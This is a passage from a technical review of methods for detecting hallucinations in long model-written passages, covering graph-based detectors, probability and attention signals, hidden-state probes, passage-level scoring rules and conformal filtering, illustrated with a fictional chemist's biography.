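HRKG-HD is ten points more accurate than GCA when the dependency is long, very slightly more accurate when it is short, and no more accurate when there is none. One would expect this pattern if the graph helps with distant dependencies. The published accuracies fit groups of 180, 84 and 36 items, which would mean HRKG-HD got 18 more items right than GCA at long distances, one more at short distances, and no more when there was no dependency.

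However, the distances come from the same kind of graph that HRKG-HD works on, so they are not an independent test of it. To fix this, someone who hasn't seen the detector's output would need to label the dependencies.

The language model that extracts the facts matters about as much as the choice of detector. When Li and colleagues replaced the extractor on 50 LHD articles, HRKG-HD's accuracy rose from 63.0% with the smallest model to 70.3% with the largest. This 7.3-point gain is larger than the 5-point gap between HRKG-HD and GCA on the full set. Running GCA with DeepSeek-V3 also changed its F1, which rose from 55.4 to 62.4 on PHD and fell from 90.7 to 73.1 on WikiBio-GPT3.

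Some of that change may come from how the two papers calculated F1. PHD has 78 articles with errors. A detector with HRKG-HD's accuracy of 71.3% can have an F1 of at most 64.5 for finding them, but the published score is 69.5. Comparing methods within the table is therefore safer than comparing the table's scores with those in other papers.

### The Lenk Prize error in both designs

A graph network can detect a false link between facts only if the triples include that link. In the Einstein example, "Einstein won the Nobel Prize and proposed relativity" is true, but "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for proposing relativity" is false. If the extractor turns both sentences into the same two triples, they produce the same graph, and the network must give them the same vectors and the same score, however many rounds of mixing it uses.

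GCA would probably miss the error about the Lenk Prize for this reason. It prompts its extractor for the most fine-grained triples possible, so the extractor is likely to put the prize and the synthesis in separate triples, and both facts may recur in the new versions. The questions don't expose the error either, because "Mara Voss" is the correct answer to "Who won the Lenk Prize and synthesised corvanol?"

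GCA could catch the error if the extractor produced the triple (Lenk Prize, awarded to Mara Voss for, synthesis of corvanol). The triple would then get no points from new versions that said the prize was for work on dyes. The object task could also catch the error if "work on dyes" was among the alternatives and the model chose it.

HRKG-HD has a better chance because the reason is a qualifier. Suppose a new version gives the same prize and year but work on dyes as the reason, and that the similarity between the two reasons is 0.4. The score is

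*C* = 1 + (1 + 0.4)/2 = 1.7

The score of 1.7 is close to the maximum of 2, so HRKG-HD catches the error only if its threshold is higher than 1.7. Adding two more correct qualifiers, such as the city and the awarding body, would raise the score to 1.85 and make the false link harder to detect. If the new version gives the year but omits the reason, the score is 2, because the formula ignores qualifiers that appear in only one version.

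The published message-passing formula can make the error even harder to detect. It replaces a node's vector with a mixture of its neighbours' vectors and has no term for the node's own. "Synthesis of corvanol" may have only one neighbour, the fact about the prize. After one round, its vector is then a transformed copy of that fact's vector, and the same happens to "work on dyes" in the other graph. The two prize facts differ only in the reason, so the vectors for the two reasons are now much more similar than before. Joining each node to itself, as Galkin and colleagues do, would reduce this effect but not remove it.

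Changing the score would fix most of these problems. A detector could compare the original wording of each qualifier directly and use the lowest similarity instead of the average. In the example, the score for the fact would fall from 1.7 out of 2 to 0.4 out of 1. If a qualifier is missing, the detector could ask the model for it directly, with a question such as "For what work did Mara Voss win the Lenk Prize?" These changes don't require message passing, but they still fail if the model gives the same wrong reason every time.

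### What an untrained network can add

Graph networks normally learn their weights from examples, but Li and colleagues describe HRKG-HD's network as "parameterized but untrained", which means that its weights keep their starting values, normally random numbers. Fang and colleagues also describe no training for GCA's network, in the paper or its appendix. Without training, a network can't learn which combinations of facts are suspicious, so it is doubtful that either network reasons about dependencies.

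A network with random weights can still do something useful. Suppose that *x* and *y* are the vectors of two neighbours, one in each graph, and that relations *r* and *s* join them to the nodes under comparison. If every relation has its own large random table of weights, suitably scaled, then before σ acts,

(*W*ᵣ*x*) · (*W*ₛ*y*) ≈ *x* · *y* if *r* and *s* are the same relation, and ≈ 0 if they differ

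The dot stands for the inner product, which measures how closely two vectors agree. The random weights distinguish different roles, so if Voss was born in Oslo in one version and moved to Oslo in another, the two links no longer count as agreement.

A detector could get the same result more simply by averaging the neighbours separately for each relation and comparing the averages. Random weights add noise to that calculation and can also cause the network to treat relations that mean the same thing as different. If an extractor writes "reason" in one version and "awarded for" in another, and the network gives each phrase its own weights, the two reasons won't contribute to the similarity.

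The attention weights probably add little. Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2018), in *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks*, found that trained attention gave nearly equal weight to all of a node's neighbours, especially when the node had few. They studied networks of scientific papers, but most nodes in a biography's graph also have few neighbours. An untrained network has even less basis for weighting one neighbour above another.

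Research on other tasks offers some support for using random weights. *R-GCN* (Degraeve, Vandewiele and colleagues, 2022) compared trained and random versions of the kind of network GCA uses. The better random version had higher average accuracy than the trained one on five of nine node-classification datasets. But the researchers also trained a classifier on labelled examples, which could learn which random features were useful. GCA and HRKG-HD have no such classifier, and cosine similarity doesn't pick out the useful features. Nodes with few connections also seemed to add noise to the random network, and removing them narrowed its gap with the trained one on two of the three datasets tested.

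When labelled examples are available, a graph network can be trained to detect hallucinations, as Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) do in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*. However, their graphs connect the words of a text rather than facts, and they require access to the model's internal attention scores.

Mixing neighbours could also help because false facts tend to occur together, even without logical dependence. A fact whose neighbours change from version to version therefore deserves more suspicion, even if the fact itself stays the same. In a biography, however, almost every fact is joined to the same person, so after two rounds of mixing, the person's unstable facts affect all the others, whether or not they depend on one another. The result is closer to a general estimate of how reliable the model is about Mara Voss than to evidence that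 her age depends on her birth year.

### What the experiments show about the graph network

Fang and colleagues cite increased similarity between nodes as evidence that their network integrates context. Average similarity rose from 0.305 to 0.486 on PHD and from 0.247 to 0.557 on WikiBio-GPT3. Li and colleagues similarly plot the vectors of matching facts and find that they form tighter clusters when the graph covers the whole article.

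Closer vectors show that mixing took place, but not that detection improved. A detector has to distinguish a false fact from its true counterpart, and this can become harder when all matching facts move closer together. If a network made every vector identical, for example, similarity would be perfect but the detector couldn't tell true facts from false ones.

Some of the increase may not come from the neighbours. Many graph networks use ReLU for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes vectors more alike because they can no longer point in opposite directions. On PHD, a wide random layer with ReLU would raise the similarity from 0.305 to about 0.49 without any mixing, which matches the whole increase. On WikiBio-GPT3, it would raise the similarity from 0.247 to about 0.45, which is roughly two thirds of the increase.

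The experiments that remove parts of each method are better evidence. When GCA compared triples without the graph network, F1 fell by 2.6 points on PHD and 7.0 on WikiBio-GPT3. This is the best support for message passing in either paper, though the accuracy difference on PHD is about 5 articles out of 300. Fang and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the test data, which alone can create small differences.

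Li and colleagues found much larger effects. The table shows passage F1 after each change:

| Version of HRKG-HD | PHD | LHD |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| No reverse verification | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| No fact nodes | 60.5 | 59.5 |
| No qualifiers | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| Plain attention, which ignores the type of relation | 51.4 | 48.2 |

Performance drops without qualifiers, which supports HRKG-HD's main idea that details such as dates and reasons should stay attached to their facts. Unlike GCA, HRKG-HD keeps most of its performance without the questions. Using plain attention lowers performance on LHD by 17.9 points. This is compatible with random weights keeping roles apart, but the drop is surprisingly large for replacing one untrained network with another.

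Every version in this table uses message passing, so the experiment can't show whether message passing helps. Testing that would require one version that compares the original Sentence-BERT vectors directly and another that averages neighbours separately for each relation. Both should use thresholds chosen on different articles. The full method should also be run with several sets of random weights, because the published tables give only one score for each version. If the scores vary by five points between sets, HRKG-HD's lead over GCA on LHD could be due to chance.

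## Reading the model's probabilities and internal states

The graph detectors, like the other resampling methods, need the model to write the passage several more times. A detector with access to the model can instead use signals that the model already produces as it writes. For each token, these include its probability, the probabilities of its alternatives, the attention weights that connect it to earlier tokens, and the hidden states, which are lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Reading these signals adds little delay, so a detector can flag an error almost as soon as it appears.

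Low token probability is a poor sign of hallucination when sentences depend on one another. Better methods either correct the probability or train a detector on labelled errors.

### Why "31" looks certain

A token's probability is conditional on everything before it, including any errors. Suppose the model was close to guessing when it wrote that Voss was born in 1931, and gave "1931" a probability of 0.2. With 1931 and 1962 already in the text, the age "31" might then have a probability of 0.95. A detector that flags improbable words would catch the birth year but miss the age.

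Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, express the problem with the law of total probability. They apply it to neighbouring tokens, but it works equally well for two facts. If *A* means that the earlier fact is true and *B* that the later one is, then

*P*(*B*) = *P*(*B* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B* | not *A*) (1 − *P*(*A*))

A model might assign a birth year a probability of 0.2 and then, given that year, assign the age "31" a probability of 0.95. If these are treated as probabilities of truth, and the age has a 0.02 chance of being right when the birth year is wrong, then the age is true with probability 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8 ≈ 0.21. The model's output for "31" is only the 0.95, which assumes the birth year is right.

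### Focus: passing doubt along attention

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, found this false certainty in a biography of the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto. The false claim that she competed at the 2012 Olympics appears twice in the text. The second "2012" had a much higher probability than the first, and the attention weights strongly connected it to the earlier phrase.

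Their method, Focus, gives each token a basic score:

*h*ᵢ = −log *p*(*t*ᵢ) + *H*ᵢ

Here *p*(*t*ᵢ) is the token's probability, and *H*ᵢ is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, which is roughly the number of tokens the model was choosing among. Focus then adds a penalty to each keyword (a name, date, number or other noun) based on the scores of earlier keywords:

*ĥ*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ + γ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *ĥ*ⱼ

The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention that keyword *i* gives to earlier keyword *j*, and γ, set to 0.9, weakens the penalty at each step. Suppose "31" has a basic score of 1 and gives 70% of its attention to "1931", which scores 12, and 30% to "1962", which scores 2. Its new score is 1 + 0.9 × (8.4 + 0.6) = 9.1, so the age now looks nearly as doubtful as the year "1931".

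But attention is only a rough sign of dependence. A true claim that attends to a doubtful one gets the same penalty as an error derived from it. Penalties also build up over a passage. If every keyword had a basic score of 1 and attended only to the keyword before it, the scores would run 1, 1.9, 2.7 and so on towards 10, so later claims would look worse just because of their position.

The researchers tested Focus on WikiBio-GPT3, adding the method's parts one at a time. GPT-3's full probabilities weren't available, so they ran the biographies through LLaMA-30B, an open model, and used its probabilities instead.

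| Version | AUC-PR, false sentences | Correlation, passages |
|---|---|---|
| Average basic score | 82.1 | 51.0 |
| Keywords only | 83.0 | 56.1 |
| With the penalty | 86.7 | 59.1 |
| With the type of each name or date | 88.9 | 76.8 |
| With a correction for rare words | 89.8 | 77.2 |

The penalty brought the largest gain in finding false sentences. But false sentences in this dataset come in runs, so any method that treats a sentence as more suspect when earlier ones were suspect should benefit, even if it doesn't trace dependencies. SelfCheckGPT's best variant scored slightly higher on both measures, but needed 20 extra versions of each passage.

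The largest gain in ranking whole passages came from a different correction, in which Focus inserts a label such as "date" before a year. The next word after "Caquatto was born in" could be a year or a town, so even the correct year has a low probability. The label makes the model divide its probability mainly among dates.

### Claim-conditioned probability

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) proposes an uncertainty measure called claim-conditioned probability (CCP). A model may be unsure which fact to mention next, how to word it, or what the fact is. Only the last is evidence of an error, so CCP tries to remove the other two.

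For each word, the method takes the model's ten likeliest alternatives and substitutes them into the claim one at a time. A small entailment model compares each result with the original. An alternative that entails the original has the same meaning, one that contradicts it gives a different answer to the same question, and a neutral one belongs to another kind of claim. The score for word *x* is

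CCP(*x*) = (total probability of alternatives that entail) / (total probability of alternatives that entail or contradict)

The original word counts as an entailing word. Suppose that after "She studied" the model gives "chemistry" a probability of 0.3, "physics" 0.1, "at" 0.4 and "under" 0.2. "At" and "under" would introduce a place or a teacher instead of a subject, so CCP excludes them and gives "chemistry" a score of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The raw probability of 0.3 made the subject look much more doubtful. A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of the scores of its words, excluding function words such as "the".

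On biographies of famous people, CCP had an AUROC of 66 for Mistral 7B, 71 for Jais 13B and 58 for GPT-3.5, compared with 59, 64 and 54 for the plain probability of the claim. These scores use labels from FActScore. On 100 claims that people labelled, CCP reached 78 and FActScore 72. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small.

CCP doesn't correct for earlier errors. The alternatives to "31" are other ages, which are all improbable after "born in 1931", so the CCP of "31" stays near 0.95. Results also worsened as the researchers included more sentences from each biography. The researchers suggest this is because models begin with easy facts and move on to harder ones, but false certainty after earlier errors could have the same effect.

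### Learning the dependence from data

Vazhentsev and colleagues return to the missing term in the law of total probability, which is the chance that a token is right if the one before it was wrong. In the 2024 version of their method, TAD, a regression model *G* estimates this from attention weights and probabilities:

*P*(*t*ᵢ) = *p*(*t*ᵢ | earlier text) *P*(*t*ᵢ₋₁) + *G* (1 − *P*(*t*ᵢ₋₁))

*G* is trained on values found by comparing generated answers with reference answers, treating a token as true if it appears in the reference, and solving the equation for *G*.

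In the 2025 version of *Unconditional Truthfulness*, they drop the equation and learn the corrected confidence *C* directly:

*C*(*t*ᵢ) = *f*(attention to recent tokens, token probabilities, *C* of recent tokens)

Here *f* is a linear regression that usually uses the previous ten tokens. Its inputs include its own earlier outputs, so training has two stages. A simple model that uses only probabilities makes the first estimates, and the final model learns from these estimates and the attention weights.

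On eleven datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, TAD averaged 0.545 at deciding which answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Plain sequence probability scored 0.336, Focus 0.305 and CCP 0.287. The next-best trained method scored 0.510, so much of TAD's lead over Focus and CCP probably comes from training. Adding probabilities and earlier confidence scores to the attention weights improved results only slightly.

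TAD is also less suited to passages than its motivation suggests. Every token in a training answer gets the same target, the quality of the whole answer, so the labels don't distinguish the false "1931" from the true "Graz". In the Voss biography, 20 words also separate "1931" from "31", so a regression with a ten-token window doesn't include the attention between them. Doubt about the year can affect the age's score only through the scores of the words in between.

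### Probes for invented names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, train a detector on errors marked within long answers. It looks for false entities, such as names, dates and citations. Their detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states. If **h**ᵢ is the hidden state of token *i* in a late layer, the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity is

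*p*ᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*)

Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Training gradually shifts emphasis from every token in an entity to the highest-scoring one, because only some of the tokens may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

To get training data, the researchers expanded LongFact with about ten times as many new prompts, including requests for biographies, citations and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, marked the entities in the answers and labelled each one, counting those with too little evidence as hallucinated. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia text, Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

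The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. HealthBench consists of medical questions that the probes were not trained on, and TriviaQA consists of short factual questions. The adapters in the last row are small trainable additions to the model that make its hidden states more useful to the probe.

| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (perplexity) | 71 | 64 | 81 |
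| Semantic entropy | 71 | 60 | 81 |
| Linear probe | 87 | 87 | 95 |
| Probe with adapters | 90 | 91 | 98 |

The linear probe's lead over the better baseline is largest on HealthBench, at 23 points, and only slightly larger on LongFact (16) than on TriviaQA's short questions (14). The length of the training answers matters more. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 10 points lower on LongFact, while probes trained only on long answers scored less than 5 points lower on short ones. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because the same annotator labelled their training and test data and the probes could learn that annotator's habits.

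A probe has an advantage with derived errors. The annotator should label "31" false even if the model gave it a high probability, so the probe can learn to flag such words. The researchers don't report results for derived errors separately, so this advantage is plausible but unconfirmed. Link errors are harder to detect because Voss, the Lenk Prize and corvanol are all real, so there is no invented entity to flag. The annotator sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, so the probes may catch some of them.

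Even the best probe is only accurate enough to suggest what to check. It found 72% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact answers at a setting that wrongly flags 10% of real ones. In a passage with 45 real entities and 5 hallucinated ones, it would flag about four of each.

### CHARM: attention as a graph

A linear probe looks at one token at a time, although the token's hidden state already reflects the earlier text. CHARM, the detector by Frasca and colleagues, makes the connections explicit. Every token is a node, and an edge joins two tokens if the attention between them exceeds a small threshold in any part of the model. Each edge carries the attention weights from all layers, and the nodes can carry hidden states. A graph network then updates each token's vector:

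*h*ᵢ′ = up(*h*ᵢ, Σⱼ msg(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ, *a*ᵢⱼ))

The sum covers the tokens *j* that token *i* attends to, and *a*ᵢⱼ holds the attention weights between them. Both "msg" and "up" are small neural networks trained on labelled hallucinations. Focus also passes information along attention, but it uses a fixed rule, whereas CHARM can learn which kinds of attention matter. CHARM can also connect "31" directly to "1931", however far apart they are.

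The evidence that CHARM's graph improves detection is mixed. When the researchers removed the edges, AUROC fell from 75.4 to 70.8 on summaries of news articles, which test faithfulness to a source, but only from 81.7 to 80.6 on arithmetic problems. On short questions about films, which test factual recall, CHARM scored 80.3, compared with 77.0 for the best ordinary probe. It has no published results on biographies or other long factual answers, where following links between distant facts should matter most.

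### When probability does no better than chance

In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that output probability and entropy can't reliably distinguish true from false claims in long answers. They had Llama 3 8B answer 200 LongFact prompts, split the answers into claims and compared 223 false claims with 223 true ones. Neither measure reliably beat guessing, whether they averaged over all tokens, used only the least certain ones or kept only names. They argue that the probabilities reflect the model's confidence in how it words a claim, not in whether the claim is true.

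Yet in Obeso and colleagues' tests, token probability had an AUROC of 76 on LongFact answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model. A test on 446 claims is very unlikely to miss an effect of that size by chance. Scoring whole claims instead of single entities probably explains some of the gap, since many words in a claim have nothing to do with its truth.

The labels may explain more, because Qin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B itself judge the search results. It accepted 2,394 claims and rejected 223, so if it wrongly rejected just 5% of the true claims, over half of the claims labeled false would be true. Better labels might reveal a weak signal, but other studies also suggest that the signal is unreliable. *HalluEntity* (Yeh et al., 2025) tested five uncertainty scores and found that they flag too much content as hallucinated and locate hallucinations poorly.

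The negative result doesn't apply to hidden states. Qin and colleagues' own probe had a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on LongFact, where guessing would get 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false claims. Asking the model whether each claim was true got 69.9%, and fine-tuning the model on labelled claims raised this to 76.1%.

Their method, RATE-FT, extends fine-tuning by also training the model to explain each verdict and to answer a question based on each claim. If the claim is false, the model is trained on the corrected answer. For the Voss biography, it might learn that "Mara Voss was born in 1931" is false and that the answer to "When was Mara Voss born?" is 1928. At run time, the detector uses only the probability of "True" as the first word of the verdict, so it doesn't have to generate the explanation.

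RATE-FT reached 79.6% on LongFact and 80.9% on biographies. Adding paraphrased claims instead of questions reached only 76.8% on LongFact, so the gain didn't come just from having more training examples. Accuracy was about the same for answers over 1,000 tokens (78.0%) as for those under 500 (77.6%). But the training and test labels came from the same process, so the detector may have learned some of the labeller's mistakes.

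RATE-FT avoids the problem with "31" differently. It judges each claim after the passage has been split, so the prompt need not include the false birth year. But it can't flag errors as the model writes, and it has to judge each claim separately.

### Differences between the studies

The published scores aren't directly comparable, because the studies use different signals, labels and models.

| Method | What it reads | Labels in the main test | Models it reads |
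|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Probabilities and attention | Human, by sentence | Open models up to 65B, reading GPT-3's text |
| CCP | Probabilities of alternative words | FActScore and human, by claim | Mostly open models up to 13B |
| TAD | Attention and probabilities | Mostly similarity to a reference, by answer | Open models of 7B to 9B |
| Entity probes | Hidden states | Claude with web search, by entity | Open models of 7B to 70B |
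| CHARM | Attention, with or without hidden states | By token or by answer | Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B |
| RATE-FT | The model's verdict on a claim | The model's reading of search results, by claim | Open models of 7B to 70B |

### Access, cost and transfer

Using these methods depends mainly on access to the model. Probes, TAD and CHARM need its hidden states or attention weights, so in practice they work only on open models or one's own. CCP needs only the probabilities of alternatives, but OpenAI's interface provided five alternatives instead of the usual ten, which may have contributed to CCP's weak results on GPT-3.5.

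A developer can partly work around this by running the finished text through an open model, as researchers did with LLaMA-30B for GPT-3's text. Obeso and colleagues found that when probes trained on one model were tested on another model's text, their AUROC was usually within 2 to 4 points of its normal value. All five models were open, and every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. A small model may lack the information needed to identify a stronger model's correct statements, so these results are weak evidence that the approach would work on text from the best current models.

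Once trained, most of these detectors add little to generation time. A linear probe adds almost nothing, TAD adds about 5%, and CCP adds 3% to 8%, not counting the time needed to split the text into claims. Labelling the training data takes the most effort. Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 labelled answers, although training on 2,000 per model gave AUROCs of 87 to 90 for the three other models they tested.

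Detectors are less certain to work outside their training data. In tests on unfamiliar question sets, TAD averaged 0.434, barely above the 0.419 for plain sequence probability, and on summaries and translations all the trained methods did much worse than plain probability. CHARM's AUROC was only 64 to 66 when it was trained on answers drawn from documents and tested on summaries, or the reverse. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, also found that detectors didn't generalize between benchmarks. When Preiß used them to mark false facts hidden in longer texts, they reached up to 96% accuracy but failed to locate the false parts precisely, probably because so little of the text was false.

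Other results on transfer are more encouraging. The entity probes worked as well on medical questions as on LongFact. MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty*, the university's account of its own research, reports that small detectors attached to a model worked on new kinds of prompts and in languages they had not been trained on. Transfer may therefore depend on how varied the training data is and how closely the new task resembles the old one.

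A probe's weights fit the hidden states of one particular model, so after an upgrade a developer has to train a new probe or keep the old model to read the new one's answers. The old labelled answers are still useful for training. A probe on Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on answers by Llama 3.1 8B as when trained on Mistral's own. But the developer needs labelled answers from the new model to test whether the probe catches that model's errors.

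## Turning claim verdicts into a verdict on the passage

Any checker that judges single claims needs a rule for combining its verdicts into one on the whole passage. The right rule depends on who will use the result. Someone deciding whether to show an answer to a patient needs to know whether it contains any serious error. A developer comparing models needs to know how common errors are, and an editor needs to know where they are.

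### The usual rules

The table applies the common rules to the Voss biography. Here, *n* is the number of claims, *S* is the number the evidence supports, and *m* is the number of sentences. The score *s*ⱼ is 1 if sentence *j* contains a false claim and 0 if it doesn't. The last column gives the result if the splitter dropped the claim that Voss won the prize for synthesising corvanol.

| Rule | Formula | All nine claims | Link claim lost |
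|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | Flag if *S* < *n* | Flagged | Flagged |
| Highest sentence score | max *s*ⱼ | 1 | 1 |
| Mean sentence score | (1/*m*) Σ *s*ⱼ | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Factual precision | *P* = *S*/*n* | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Recall to *K*, with *K* = 10 | *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1@*K*, with *K* = 10 | 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The any-error rule flags the passage either way, but only because three other claims are false.

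With yes-or-no verdicts, taking the highest sentence score is the same as applying the any-error rule. The two differ when a detector gives graded scores, because the any-error rule then requires a threshold. The mean can hide a single serious error. Suppose one biography has 19 sentences that score 0.1 and one that scores 0.9, while a second has 20 sentences that all score 0.2. The mean ranks the second as worse (0.20 against 0.14), although only the first contains a sentence that is probably false.

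Factual precision favours short answers. A one-claim biography that correctly states that Voss was a chemist would score 100%. Recall to *K* corrects for this by setting *K*, the number of supported claims a full answer should reach. With *K* = 10, the one-claim biography has a recall of 0.1 and an F1@*K* of 0.18. If no claim is supported, F1@*K* is 0.

The choice of *K* can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose one model writes 10 claims, all true, and another writes 40, of which 36 are true. The first model scores higher at *K* = 10 (1.00 to 0.95), but the second scores higher at *K* = 40 (0.90 to 0.40). Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, who take the measure from Wei and colleagues, set *K* to the median number of claims, which is a reasonable default if every model gets the same *K*. Recall to *K* also counts any supported claim, however trivial, so it measures how much the model wrote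 correctly, not whether it covered the important facts.

### Counting derived errors

Four claims in the Voss biography are false, but two of them, her age and the record, follow from the wrong birth year. A root error is a false claim that doesn't follow from another false claim in the passage. The biography has two root errors, the birth year and the reason for the prize.

A checker can tell root errors from derived ones by testing whether a claim would be true if the claims it rests on were true. Voss's age and the record both pass this test. If the passage had given her age as 29, that claim would fail and count as another root error.

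Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, asked this question of people labelling steps in GPT-4's solutions to competition mathematics problems. GPT-4o had drawn a graph showing which steps depended on which. Half of the graphs that contained any false step had a link between two false steps. The researchers used the labels to filter solutions, but the labels would also be enough to count root errors.

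Biographies are harder to graph, and when Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it with FActScore biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops. A model that has to supply links where few exist may invent them. Loops can also arise from real dependencies, because once the year of the prize is known, the birth year and the age can each be worked out from the other. A simpler checker could look only for claims that a reader could work out from others, such as ages, durations and records. It could then count a wrong birth year and a matching wrong age as one mistake, even if it couldn't tell which came first.

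Derived errors should count in full when the score is meant to measure harm to the reader. Someone who quotes only the sentence about the youngest winner spreads a falsehood, even if the error began in an earlier sentence. In a medical answer, a wrong body weight may do less harm than the wrong dose calculated from it.

Counting root errors is more useful for diagnosing a model than counting every false claim. Suppose two models get the same birth year wrong, and the second also infers an age and a record from it. The second model has made three false claims, but all three come from the one fact that both models lacked. A developer who looks only at factual precision would conclude that the second model has less factual knowledge, and might train it to avoid valid inferences.

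There are two ways to adjust precision for this. Treating the derived errors as acceptable gives 7/9, or 78%, for the Voss biography, and leaving them out gives 5/7, or 71%. Neither has become standard, so reporting ordinary precision alongside the number of root errors is clearer.

### Length, clustering and error-free passages

Factual precision, the share of claims that are true, can be high even when few passages are error-free. If each claim is true with probability *p*, independently of the others, a passage of *n* claims is error-free with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% precision, a passage of 50 claims has a 36% chance of being error-free (0.98⁵⁰). For 90% of such passages to be error-free, precision would have to be about 99.8%.

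Clustering changes this result without changing the average. Suppose that half the passages are about familiar subjects and perfect, while the other half have 96% precision. Average precision is still 98%, but more passages are error-free:

| Claims per passage | Every passage at 98% | Half at 100%, half at 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 83% |
| 50 | 36% | 56% |
| 100 | 13% | 51% |

For a fixed average precision and length, such differences between passages can only raise the error-free share, because *p*ⁿ is a convex function of *p*, so the gain from the better passages outweighs the loss from the worse ones. Runs of errors within a passage have a similar effect. If 2% of claims are false overall, but a false claim is followed by another 20% of the time, about 44% of 50-claim passages are error-free.

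The two measures can rank models differently. In OpenAI's test on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, o3 made slightly fewer false claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but more of its answers contained a major error (22.0% against 20.6%). The gaps are small, and o3's answers contained more claims. If errors were independent, about 29% of answers from GPT-5 with reasoning would contain an error, given its share of false claims, but OpenAI found a major error in fewer than 5%. Either most of the errors were minor or they were concentrated in a few answers, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

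OpenAI now reports the share of answers with any factual error as well as the share of false claims. Both are useful because a model could halve its false claims by improving only its worst answers, without reducing the number of answers that contain an error. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August update, the larger model, Sol, had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts.

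Dependence also matters when a checker combines probabilities within one passage. If *q*ᵢ is the probability that claim *i* is false, the expected number of errors is Σ *q*ᵢ, whether or not the errors depend on one another. The chance of at least one error does depend on it:

max *q*ᵢ ≤ *P*(at least one error) ≤ min(1, Σ *q*ᵢ)

Suppose Voss's birth year and her age each have a 0.5 chance of being false. If they are always true or false together, the chance that at least one of them is false is 0.5, but treating them as independent gives 0.75. A checker that multiplies probabilities across a long biography with many related claims will tend to overstate the chance that the biography contains an error.

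False alarms add up in the same way. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of true claims, and these mistakes are independent, the any-error rule would flag 64% of 50-claim passages with no false claims. A threshold chosen on short articles will therefore be too strict for long ones.

### Removing doubtful claims with a guarantee

A system can delete the doubtful claims and keep the rest, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole passage. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to choose the cutoff for deletion so that the remaining text is error-free with a stated probability. The method, conformal factuality, uses *n* calibration passages in which people have labelled every claim, and an acceptable error rate α, such as 0.1.

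1. A detector gives each claim in the calibration passages a confidence score.
2. For each passage *i*, the system records *V*ᵢ, the highest score of any false claim. This is the cutoff that would have removed every error.
3. It sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes the one in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This value is the threshold.
4. In a new passage, it keeps only the claims that score above the threshold, and a language model merges them into a text.

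The guarantee is

*P*(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

It holds if the calibration passages and the new one are exchangeable, which means any order of them is equally likely. The new passage's *V* is then equally likely to take any position among the *n* + 1 values, so the chance that it is among the lowest *k* is at least *k*/(*n* + 1). With 50 calibration passages and a 90% target, *k* is 46 and the chance is 46/51, just over 90%.

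The method is well suited to text with dependent sentences because its guarantee requires the passages to be exchangeable but doesn't require the claims within a passage to be independent. Errors can cluster or follow from one another without weakening the guarantee, since each passage contributes only one value of *V*.

Suppose that the threshold is 0.75, the false reason for Voss's prize scores 0.70, and the other false claims score lower. If her birthplace, her studies, the prize and the synthesis all score above 0.75, they stay. If the move to Oslo scores 0.65, it is removed even though it is true. The remaining claims are all correct, but merging them can still introduce a false one. For example, a model given "won the Lenk Prize in 1962" and "synthesised corvanol" might write "won the Lenk Prize for synthesising corvanol". The guarantee assumes that merging adds no claims, so someone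 should check the merged text for new links between them.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers and labelled 50 from each of three datasets themselves. They scored each claim by how often it recurred in five further answers. About a quarter of the FActScore biographies were error-free before filtering. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For example, a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his birth date and his award nominations but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

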